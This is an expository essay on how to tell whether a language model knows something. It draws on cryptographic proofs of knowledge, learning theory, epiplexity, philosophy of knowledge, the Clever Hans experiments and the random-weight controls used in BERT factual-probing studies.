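The person who writes the prompt and the filter that chooses among outputs are also translators. A program that prints random legal moves will play chess like a grandmaster if a grandmaster rejects all the bad ones. To test whether the translator is supplying the knowledge, one can replace the model with an enumerator. If the results are just as good with a similar search budget, the model was only enumerating. It also helps to use a translator that couldn't do the task itself, such as a proof checker, which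 can't find proofs by itself but still adds information by accepting or rejecting candidates.

### When a machine knows a secret

Cryptographers have a precise definition of what it means for a machine to know something, because people often have to prove that they hold a secret, such as a key, without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea informally, and *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gave a definition that many cryptographers have adopted. Its central idea is that a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called the knowledge extractor, can use the machine to extract the secret. The extractor may send the machine any messages and run it repeatedly.

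Let p be the probability that the machine passes a test for the secret belonging to an input x. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, require the extractor to output the secret in an expected number of steps no greater than

q(length of x) / (p − κ),

where q is a fixed polynomial. The number κ is called the knowledge error, and it allows for machines that pass without the secret. If p is no greater than κ, the definition requires nothing. One extractor has to work for every machine and every input, so nobody can cheat by hiding a particular secret inside it.

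A standard example uses two diagrams, each made of numbered points joined by lines. The secret is a renumbering of the points that turns the first diagram into the second. In each round, the machine presents a third diagram, which should be a new, randomly renumbered copy of the other two. The tester then tosses a coin and asks for the renumbering that turns either the first or the second diagram into this copy. A machine without the secret can renumber the first diagram itself, but it can then answer only the question about the first, so it passes half the time and the knowledge error is 1/2.

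The extractor runs the machine twice with the same random numbers, so that it presents the same copy, and asks a different question each time. If both answers are correct, the extractor combines them into a renumbering from the first diagram to the second, which is the secret. Let f be the share of copies for which the machine can answer both questions. For any other copy it can answer at most one, so its pass rate p is at most f + (1 − f)/2, and f is at least 2(p − 1/2). A machine that passes 75 percent of the time can therefore answer both questions for at least half of its copies, and the extractor needs about two attempts. A machine that passes 50.1 percent of the time may require 500. At 50 percent, the lower bound on f is zero, so extraction is no longer guaranteed. Repeating the test also makes passing by luck less likely. A machine without the secret passes 20 rounds in a row about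 once in a million tries.

Earlier definitions of a proof of knowledge guaranteed extraction only from machines whose success rate was above a threshold. Bellare and Goldreich objected that this left a gap in security proofs. For example, Alice may send Bob a secret only if he convinces her that he already has it. If Bob convinces her sometimes, but at a rate below the threshold, the old definitions aren't enough to prove that she reveals nothing new. Bellare and Goldreich's 1992 definition instead allows the extractor more time as the success rate falls.

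A machine that guesses a 40-bit access code at random has a success probability of 2^-40, even if it happens to guess right once. If the knowledge error is also 2^-40, the definition gives no reason to say that the machine knows the code. If the knowledge error is zero, the extractor gets about 2^40 times as long as it would for a machine that always succeeds. In that time it could try every code without using the machine, so extracting the code wouldn't show that the machine knew it.

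A model that succeeds half the time is harder to classify, because an average score of 50 percent can describe different cases. If the model outputs the correct 40-bit code in half of its samples, an extractor that can check codes needs two samples on average, so the model knows the code. If it answers half of all yes/no questions correctly, the knowledge error is 1/2 and it may know nothing. If it always solves the same half of the problems in a test and never solves the others, it knows the solutions to the ones it solves, because the definition applies to each input separately.

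The success rate can also vary with a machine's random seed. Bellare and Goldreich describe a machine that always passes with half of its seeds and almost never passes with the other half. An extractor that picks one seed and keeps trying may run for an exponentially long time, and these bad runs dominate its average running time. The extractor can avoid this by giving up after a while and trying a new seed, and it should need about two seeds. When nobody knows how the success rates vary, the extractor runs many searches in parallel, each with a different time limit. Goldreich's later *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* proposes a stricter definition that limits the running time itself instead of its average.

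Unlike Kt, the definition counts each call to the machine as a single step, however long the machine computes, so a machine that searched exhaustively for a century on every call would count as knowing the answer. Bellare and Goldreich intended this because they wanted the definition to also cover machines with unlimited computing power. For a real model, the search budget has to be added separately.

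### Generating a language without identifying it

An extractor can check whether it has found the secret, but a language model learns mostly from examples of text, without a complete set of rules. In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold studied what a learner can do from examples alone. He treated a language as any set of strings, such as all English sentences or all programs that run. A teacher secretly picks a language from an infinite list, which the learner also has, and presents its strings one by one. The teacher can choose any order, but every string in the language must eventually appear. The teacher never presents strings from outside the language or comments on the learner's guesses. The learner identifies the language if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

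Gold proved that no method can do this in general. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains why with an example about number sequences, simplified here. The candidate languages are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "all integers from a upward". The teacher presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The teacher then presents −1 and continues upward from the last number until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then presents −2, and so on. If the learner stops making these guesses, the teacher keeps counting upward and the learner never identifies the language. If the guesses never stop, the teacher presents every integer, so the language is "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

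Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that, from some point on, the learner must output only new strings from the language, without having to name it. In the example this is easy, because the learner can always add one to the largest number so far. They proved that some algorithm can do this whenever the candidate languages are all infinite and can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even when identification is impossible.

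A learner can fail if it uses the first candidate that fits the examples and moves on only when an example rules it out. Suppose the list begins with all integers, then the even integers, then the multiples of 4, and the teacher has picked the even integers. Every example fits the first candidate, so the learner keeps it forever and may go on producing odd numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead looks for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits them. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t candidates and outputs a new string from the last critical one. If the teacher has presented 4, 8 and 12, all three candidates are critical, so the algorithm outputs another multiple of 4, such as 16. When the teacher presents 6, the multiples of 4 no longer fit the examples, so the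 algorithm switches to the even integers.

The proof depends on two facts. First, the true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because only finitely many candidates come before it, and any that doesn't contain the whole language is ruled out once the teacher presents a string it lacks. Second, every critical candidate is a subset of all the earlier critical ones. So once the true language is critical and among the first t candidates, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, and all its strings are valid. The algorithm can't compare infinite sets directly, so it compares longer and longer finite portions of them, which only requires checking whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.

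The theorem shows that a program can produce correct new outputs forever even when no one can tell from its guesses which language it has learned. Nobody tells the program which outputs are valid, so it isn't an enumerator with a filter. But it starts with a lot of information, because the true language is on its list. It also can't detect when its mistakes have ended.

To guarantee valid outputs, the algorithm may use smaller and smaller parts of the language and never return to the rest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. Reviewing later work in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) report that two other groups found trade-offs between valid outputs and full coverage.

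A short argument shows why full coverage is so hard. Suppose that, from some point on, a generator could output every string in the language and no others, and that somebody could check whether it can output a given string. They could compare the generator's possible outputs with each candidate language on more and more strings, naming the first match each time. Eventually they would always name the right language. They would then have identified the language, which Gold proved impossible in general.

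Li and colleagues also compared generation with prediction, where a learner sees labeled examples and then judges whether a new string belongs to the language. They found some sets of candidate languages for which a learner can generate but not predict, and others for which it can predict but not generate. A model that writes valid programs may therefore be unable to tell whether somebody else's program is valid. They also determined when a fixed number of examples is enough to generate, whatever the language and the order of the examples. This holds if the candidates that still fit after that many examples always have infinitely many strings in common, because the learner can then safely output any shared string it hasn't seen.

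### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure in January 2026 that combines description length with a limit on computing time. Consider every program that assigns probabilities to some data and runs within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length to the average codelength of the data under its probabilities:

|P| + average codelength of the data under P.

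The epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length |P| of the program with the lowest total. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The codelength is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. A repetitive text has little of either. Random keystrokes have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability describes them as well as possible.

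The measure differs most from K and Kt for pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has low K and low Kt because a short, fast program prints it from the seed. For an observer without the seed, its entropy is nearly as high as that of real coin tosses, and its epiplexity is close to zero. The best possible training on such data turns a model into an enumerator. Fortnow (2026) proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that if a model fits the data as well as any efficient model can, it must give all strings nearly equal probability.

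Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three apparent paradoxes. One is that, in standard information theory, a deterministic computation cannot create information, yet AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm and ended up with megabytes of weights that let it play better than any human. The rules determine good play, but an observer with limited time can't work it out from them directly.

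They tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under a rule with periodic behavior, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under a chaotic rule they made no progress, and under a rule that produces complex patterns they kept improving. Only this last rule produced data with high epiplexity, although the three rules are about equally short.

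The second paradox concerns order. In standard theory, a pair of objects contains the same amount of information whichever comes first. But it is easy to pick two primes and multiply them, and hard to find the primes from a given product. Fortnow's paper describes the general case, in which a program chooses a random x, computes f(x), and prints f(x) followed by x, where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The x it prints is always correct, but the program couldn't find x if someone else chose f(x). Testers should therefore choose the questions themselves, since a model that writes its own can start from the answers.

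Order also affected training on chess games. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on the moves followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the second order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

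According to the third paradox, a model trained to match the probabilities of data can't learn more than the process that generated it. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, who pointed out that a model has to solve a murder mystery to predict the culprit's name, while the novelist could have chosen the culprit at the start. In a similar experiment, a model predicted the output of a chaotic cellular automaton with some cells of the starting row hidden. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which would make sense if the model had learned to try every possibility, although the program that generated the data contained no such search.

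An observer with less computing time may need to learn more structure than one with more time. When models predicted the complex automaton's final row directly, they had to learn about its recurring patterns, and the measured epiplexity rose at first as computation increased. With enough computation, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably by learning the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

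Epiplexity is difficult to measure because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as substitutes and estimate how much information training puts into their weights. The simpler estimate adds up how far the loss (the codelength per token) at each point in training exceeds its final value. The more rigorous estimate computes the bits needed to guide a student model with samples from a teacher model, and takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though the two rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a low-compute signal for training a model directly.

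With equal amounts of computation, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it improves performance on many other tasks. In a separate comparison, a method of choosing training data that had improved results on other tasks selected data with higher epiplexity.

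Epiplexity improves on K by taking time into account, and on codelength by separating structure from noise. But the evidence that it predicts useful learning comes from a few comparisons, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about any particular task. Assuming that functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of its size, while their estimates for real data grow much faster. Epiplexity also describes a whole dataset, not a single answer. It can indicate that a model must have learned a lot from a collection of chess games, but not whether the model knows the best move in a particular position.

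## Philosophical arguments about what knowing requires

### Who solved the problem in the *Meno*

The dispute over who supplied a correct answer goes back at least to Plato's *Meno* (about 385 BCE). Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks a slave boy, whom nobody has taught geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet, and Socrates gets him to work out that the area would then be sixteen. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The boy counts four half-squares inside it, which make eight square feet, and points to the diagonal as the answer.

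Socrates insists that he only asked questions and that the answers were the boy's own. He infers that the boy's soul always had this knowledge and that learning is a kind of remembering. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reconstruct the argument, and one of the premises is that nobody told the boy what to say.

That premise is hard to accept. Socrates drew the diagonal himself after the boy had given two wrong answers. Its length is the square root of 8, about 2.83 feet, which no fraction equals exactly, so the boy could have tried fractions forever without finding it. Socrates also filtered the boy's answers by showing him that the first two were wrong. Still, the boy did the arithmetic and could follow why the last square had the right area. Socrates taught him the construction and drew out his ability to check it. Socrates could have tested how much the boy contributed by leading him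 just as gently toward a wrong construction and seeing whether he objected.

In Plato's account, the boy so far has only new opinions about the result. Socrates compares them to a dream and expects them to become knowledge only if people keep asking the boy the same questions "in different forms".

Later philosophers proposed further requirements for knowledge, including an informational link to the fact, freedom from luck, an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and belief. Three imaginary systems help compare these conditions. An enumerator prints "The capital of France is" followed by each city in turn. A lucky sampler picks one city uniformly at random and happens to print Paris. A reliable model prints Paris nearly every time.

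### A link of information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information. A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) gives the example of a fuel gauge, which carries the information that there is gas in the tank if its reading makes this certain.

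The enumerator's list includes Paris whatever the capital of France is, so it carries no information about the capital. Neither does the lucky sampler's output. Dretske compares such cases to tea leaves. Unless the arrangement of the leaves somehow depends on what is going to happen, it carries no information about the future, even when a prediction based on it comes true.

The reliable model is harder to judge. Its answer depends on the facts, but through a long chain: people observed and recorded something, others copied it, training fitted the weights to the copies, and sampling produced a word. No step is perfect, and Dretske had reasons to insist on a probability of 1. If 90 percent were enough, two steps of 91 percent each would pass the information on, but the two together, at about 83 percent, might not. Also, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and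 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

To avoid the conclusion that nobody knows anything, Dretske treated some background conditions as fixed. For example, people reading a measuring instrument normally ignore the possibility that its spring could break. Someone could likewise treat the accuracy of reference books about capital cities as fixed. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes considers the requirement of certainty a mistake, though not one that ruins the theory. With a lower threshold, a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 could count as knowing.

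The information also has to cause the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. Someone who would take any knock to mean that the friend had arrived doesn't know that the friend is there, even when the knocks follow the pattern. Similarly, a model that answers yes to every question of the form "Is this city the capital of that country?" doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France, even though it answers that question correctly.

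Dretske took his mathematics from communication theory, which measures how much information a signal carries but not what the information is. Description length has the same limit. A model that has memorized a long hoax biography may hold a million bits about the text, as measured by K(x) − K(x|θ), even if every sentence in the biography is false. For Dretske, false information isn't information at all. The model's output could show that such a text exists, but it would reveal nothing about the person's life.

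A program that retains more information about its input can recognize less. To recognize the letter A, a program has to discard the size, color and orientation of each letter it reads. Dretske argues that a program that merely passed on everything it received would recognize nothing.

He limited his theory to facts that people can perceive and that could have been otherwise. The fact that 43 × 37 = 1,591 has a probability of 1 even without a signal, so no signal can carry information about it. Description length has much the same limitation.

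### Freedom from luck

Bertrand Russell described a person who correctly believes it is noon after looking at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a good reason for the belief, but it is true only by luck, so they don't know the time. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways to rule out such luck.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would not believe it, by the same method, if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. The stopped clock fails this condition because it would show noon at any hour. The enumerator and the lucky sampler fail because nothing about France affects what they print. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would have been different and the reliable model would presumably print Lyon. But if France had moved it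 last week, the model would still print Paris until somebody retrained it or told it about the move. Whether the model meets the condition therefore depends on which of these possibilities is closer to what actually happened. Sensitivity is also no test of mathematical knowledge, since a mathematical truth could not have been false.

Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson defend a different condition, called safety, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. Sosa and Williamson allow no errors in any similar situation, while Pritchard tolerates a few in the less similar ones. For mathematics, Pritchard also considers what else the same method would lead the person to believe. An enumerator of equations prints 43 × 37 = 1,591, which could not be false, but the same method also prints the false equation 43 × 37 = 1,592.

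For a generative model, the most similar situations are other samples from the same probabilities, so safety is unusually easy to test. The lucky sampler fails this test. Under a strict reading of safety, a model that prints Lyon once in 1,000 samples also does not know the answer, even when it prints Paris. Lowering the temperature nearly to zero would almost eliminate the error without changing the weights, and it seems odd that a sampling setting could turn ignorance into knowledge. It is more natural to say that the setting affects how reliably the model expresses what it knows.

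A model can supply 30 bits toward an answer and still be wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so its rare correct answers are far from safe. Some philosophers have argued that safety isn't the right condition for knowledge either, offering cases of safe beliefs that are still true by luck and of knowledge that isn't safe.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Dretske argues that a person who sees Jimmy come through the door doesn't know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Knowing seems to require being able to tell the truth from likely alternatives.

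The enumerator treats all cities alike, and the lucky sampler could just as easily have printed Lyon. Neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but a filter can supply that ability. For example, an enumerator paired with a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The pair is therefore safe, meaning it could not easily have accepted a wrong answer, and it can tell proofs from failed attempts, though only the checker makes that distinction.

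A model can reliably produce right answers and still be unable to judge whether an answer is right, as Li and colleagues found for some sets of languages. Researchers have also found models that rank a correct answer above its rivals but almost never output it. The cryptographers' definition of knowledge doesn't require the machine to judge anything, because the extractor can do the checking. Tests of judgment also need more questions than open-ended tests, because a correct yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

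### Belief and endorsement

An encyclopedia carries information about capitals but believes nothing, which is enough to disqualify it on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a language model would need to have something like beliefs. They look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false, and propose four standards for it, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

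- Accuracy: the marking is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: if it marks a sentence as true, it marks the negation as false, and rewording makes no difference.
- Uniformity: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to determine what to output.

Researchers look for such markings with probes, separate programs that read a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence. One team's probes separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but none of the sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had probably found some other property that coincides with truth in simple sentences. To test whether a model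 uses a marking, an experimenter can alter it. If shifting the marking for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false makes the model recommend a newspaper for the rain, the model was probably using that marking.

The enumerator and the lucky sampler don't mark sentences this way, since they treat a sentence and its negation alike. The evidence about real models is mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, although it should not affect an ideal reasoner. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tests stability by trying to argue models out of basic beliefs, for instance by telling a model that it only repeats patterns from its training data. A model that gives up a true belief under this pressure also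 has trouble meeting the safety condition on knowledge, because a slightly different conversation would have produced a wrong answer.

A model's output probabilities don't directly measure its beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that a token's probability concerns a piece of text, while a degree of belief concerns what the text means. A model may give "Paris" a low probability as the first word of its answer because "The" is more likely, and it may give a false sentence a high probability because it is writing a novel. A codelength therefore measures how well a model predicts a sentence, not whether the model in any sense endorses it.

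### Knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A witty person can tell good jokes without being able to state any rules for them. Ryle argued that skill cannot always consist in consulting rules first, because people can consult rules well or badly, and doing it well would require further rules. He recognized skill by repeated success under changing conditions. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye once may be lucky, but a skilled one can do it again when the wind strengthens and the target moves.

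By this standard, a reliable model can know how to write software whether or not it believes anything. A model that samples a correct program by luck doesn't know how, because it fails on the next try. Neither does one that enumerates possible programs without selecting for correct ones. The boy in the *Meno* would meet the standard if he could double squares of other sizes the next day.

But a large enough table of stored responses would pass too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine of this kind, later called Blockhead, which works much like the table Aaronson describes. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence, though its table contains plenty of true bits. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models memorize some of their training text, but their capacity to memorize is limited, and they also produce text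 that isn't in the training data.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which depends on the causes of behavior as well as the behavior itself. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, and another has learned the 20 words. Both understand every sentence, so they hold the same number of bits about the 100 meanings. But if the second speaker forgets a name, they can no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it, while the first speaker can forget one sentence and still understand the rest. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a model by disabling parts of it.

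### Whether language models know anything

Disagreements about language models are often about which of these conditions matter. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists. They found inconsistencies and gaps in how AI researchers use the word, compared with these definitions.

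Many skeptics argue from how models work. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) holds that a model by itself doesn't "really" know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. The paper allows that the idea of a whole system built around a model having beliefs at least makes sense. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from prediction confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a byproduct. Millière and Buckner add that later training optimizes models for more than prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces many strong denials to misconceptions about human cognition and AI. These replies defeat the argument from prediction, but they don't establish that any particular model knows anything.

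In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson respond to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had credited language models with "instrumental knowledge" of tasks and possibly with knowledge of the world. Goddu and colleagues argue that models are tools, and that only the people who make and use tools have knowledge. A map, for example, doesn't know the way home. The paper also distinguishes prediction from causal understanding. Someone who watches colored lights on a wall can learn to predict that green follows red without learning that a traffic light outside produces them.

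The objection about tools concerns what kind of thing can know, so no test score could answer it. The objection is less convincing for models that act. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably do this.

Evidence can bear on the objection about causes. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed an internal map of the board. When they flipped a square on that map, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Later work found that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Even so, at least in this one small artificial setting, the model had learned more than which move usually follows which.

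Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Millière and Buckner summarize them, defend a particularly strong version of the view that chatbots have beliefs and intentions. They argue that people naturally say chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so the everyday judgment supports attributing both to chatbots. But people would say the same of Blockhead, and of an enumerator with a hidden person choosing its lines.

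Some accounts of knowledge don't require models to have beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but attributes "knowledge-like functional states" to them, and assesses whether a system has the evidence to support what it asserts. A chatbot without access to tracking data has no basis for saying that a package will arrive on Tuesday, even if the package does arrive that day. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that the outputs mean anything, yet accepts that people can gain knowledge from them. On that view, a model's output can be useful evidence in the way that a thermometer reading is.

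### What counting bits can establish

Most of these theories require a correct answer to depend on the fact, and that dependence must have a source. If a system names the right capital for 20 countries in a row on the first try, about 150 bits of information came from a source other than chance. Comparing its success rate with and without the prompt, the fine-tuning and the filter can show which source it was. If someone who knew the capitals selected the answers, the system was not safe from error without that person, and the knowledge was theirs. For mathematics and skills, where there is little or nothing to explain in terms of description length, the comparison must also count search time.

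A negative result is more conclusive than a positive one. If the weights supply no more information than blind chance would, then on nearly every theory the model doesn't know the contingent fact in question. But even if the weights supply all the bits, an encyclopedia or a memorized hoax could do the same. Whether the model knows anything still depends on whether the information is true, what the model can do with it and, for many philosophers, whether the model believes it.

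## Experiments that vary the prompt or the way answers are read out

The owner of a Berlin horse called Clever Hans, Mr. von Osten, believed he had taught him to read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him using questioners who didn't know the answers and so couldn't give them away.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1907) showed the horse cards with numbers. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98 percent of 42 tests. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8 percent of 49. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31.

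Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 percent of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of those in which he couldn't. Without realizing it, the questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which was his signal to stop.

Pfungst would have missed this with a weaker control. Von Osten had first offered smaller blinders, and in more than a third of the tests with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72 percent of these doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as cases where Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it look as if Hans needed no signals. Pfungst also gave Hans little credit for a correct answer of three, because Hans tended to tap three whatever the question was.

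The same design can reveal that a model answered from what it already knew when it was supposed to use the prompt. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) describes a life-science benchmark in which a model predicts, from a dossier of evidence, whether a project advanced in clinical development. Without the dossiers, the model was still right in 84.9 percent of 238 cases. When the researchers asked it only to recall the recorded outcome, it was right in 83.6 percent, and the two sets of answers agreed 93.7 percent of the time. The model had probably remembered the outcomes, so a high score on this benchmark does little to show that it can weigh evidence.

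### Facts that enter through the prompt

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran a version of Pfungst's test on BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanks in sentences. They used a benchmark of about 34,000 facts in 41 categories, such as places of birth and manufacturers. With prompts written by people, such as "Dante was born in ___", BERT's first choice was right for 31.1 percent of the facts.

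Other researchers had treated such scores as a lower bound on what BERT had stored, because a better prompt might retrieve more. They searched for better prompts using up to 1,000 extra facts per category, none of which appeared in the test. A program called AutoPrompt searched for strings of words, which were often gibberish, and raised the score to 42.2 percent. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, directly adjusts vectors, the lists of numbers that a model receives in place of words, and reached 48.6 percent.

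The extra facts can give away some answers, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born. In some categories most of the answers are the same, and a program that always gave the most common answer in each category scored 17.3 percent without any language model. Another program also used the words in each subject's name, so it could learn that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, and it scored 24.6 percent.

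Zhong and colleagues then optimized prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which cannot have stored any facts. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8 percent with the trained weights and 19.9 percent with the random ones. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers were the most common answer in their category, which the optimization had put into the prompt. For capitals, where no answer is common, the random model scored zero and the trained one about 61 percent.

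A test with random weights can underestimate how much a prompt contributes, because an optimizer can exploit more in trained weights than in random ones. AutoPrompt scored zero in every category with random weights. With the trained BERT, it found prompts for six categories that produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of them, a string of words ending in "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Ordinary English can also do this to some extent. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent.

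Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't tell us how much BERT knew, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the random model got right. Zhong and colleagues instead separated the facts that simple statistics or a retrained random BERT could predict from those that neither could.

| Prompts | All facts | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
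| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the human prompts comes almost entirely from the predictable facts. OptiPrompt also gained 8.7 points on the other facts, so BERT probably had stored more than the human prompts brought out, although some of these facts may be predictable in ways nobody tested. The optimized prompts also caused new mistakes. Both methods led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, the most common continent in the data.

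A wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that asking for each fact in many different ways revealed more than the best single wording did. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context, for example after reading the source text up to that point. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased and in whichever direction it is asked. The first definition has the weakness that Zhong and colleagues identified, since a long passage may help a model guess. The second resembles Socrates's requirement that the slave boy answer the same questions in different forms.

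### What training the input can do

Random weights cannot contain facts about the world, but they can be useful for other tasks. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with random middle layers. They trained only the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into probabilities. These networks scored 100 percent on four tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, adding numbers on a clock with 199 hours, finding an item in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance.

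The networks also solved new problems, so the trained layers had not simply memorized the answers. But when Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer on clock addition, the network got 47.9 percent of the training problems right and 0.4 percent of the new ones, about what guessing would achieve.

The random networks did badly when there was no rule to find. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained networks to memorize the assignments. A fully trained network learned 80.5 percent of them, and one with random middle layers learned 4.5 percent. The second network had fewer trainable parameters, which explains part of the gap, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 in the fully trained network.

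Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random network can already perform the four tasks and only needs a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. It is at least as reasonable to credit the training, which had to find that encoding among a vast number of useless ones, much as a reader in Borges's library has to find the right book. Either way, if a method works equally well on random weights, its success on a pretrained model is not evidence that pretraining taught the model anything.

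In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to encode each text, without changing the model's weights. From that vector, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent of the tokens correct. For random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens.

The difference arises because the model can predict part of an ordinary text without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much the vector reduced the text's codelength. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for old books, which the model had probably seen in training, about 4,800 for fan fiction published after the model's release, and about 4,500 for random words. The vectors supplied nearly the same amount of information whether or not the model could have seen the text before.

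This is possible because one vector contains thousands of numbers. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits. A test of memorization therefore has to count the information in the prompt. A later test does this by using the shortest successful prompt.

### Probes and random labels

Probes, small programs that researchers train to read a model's internal activity, raise the same problem. A probe might detect a property that the model has worked out, or it might learn the task from its own training examples.

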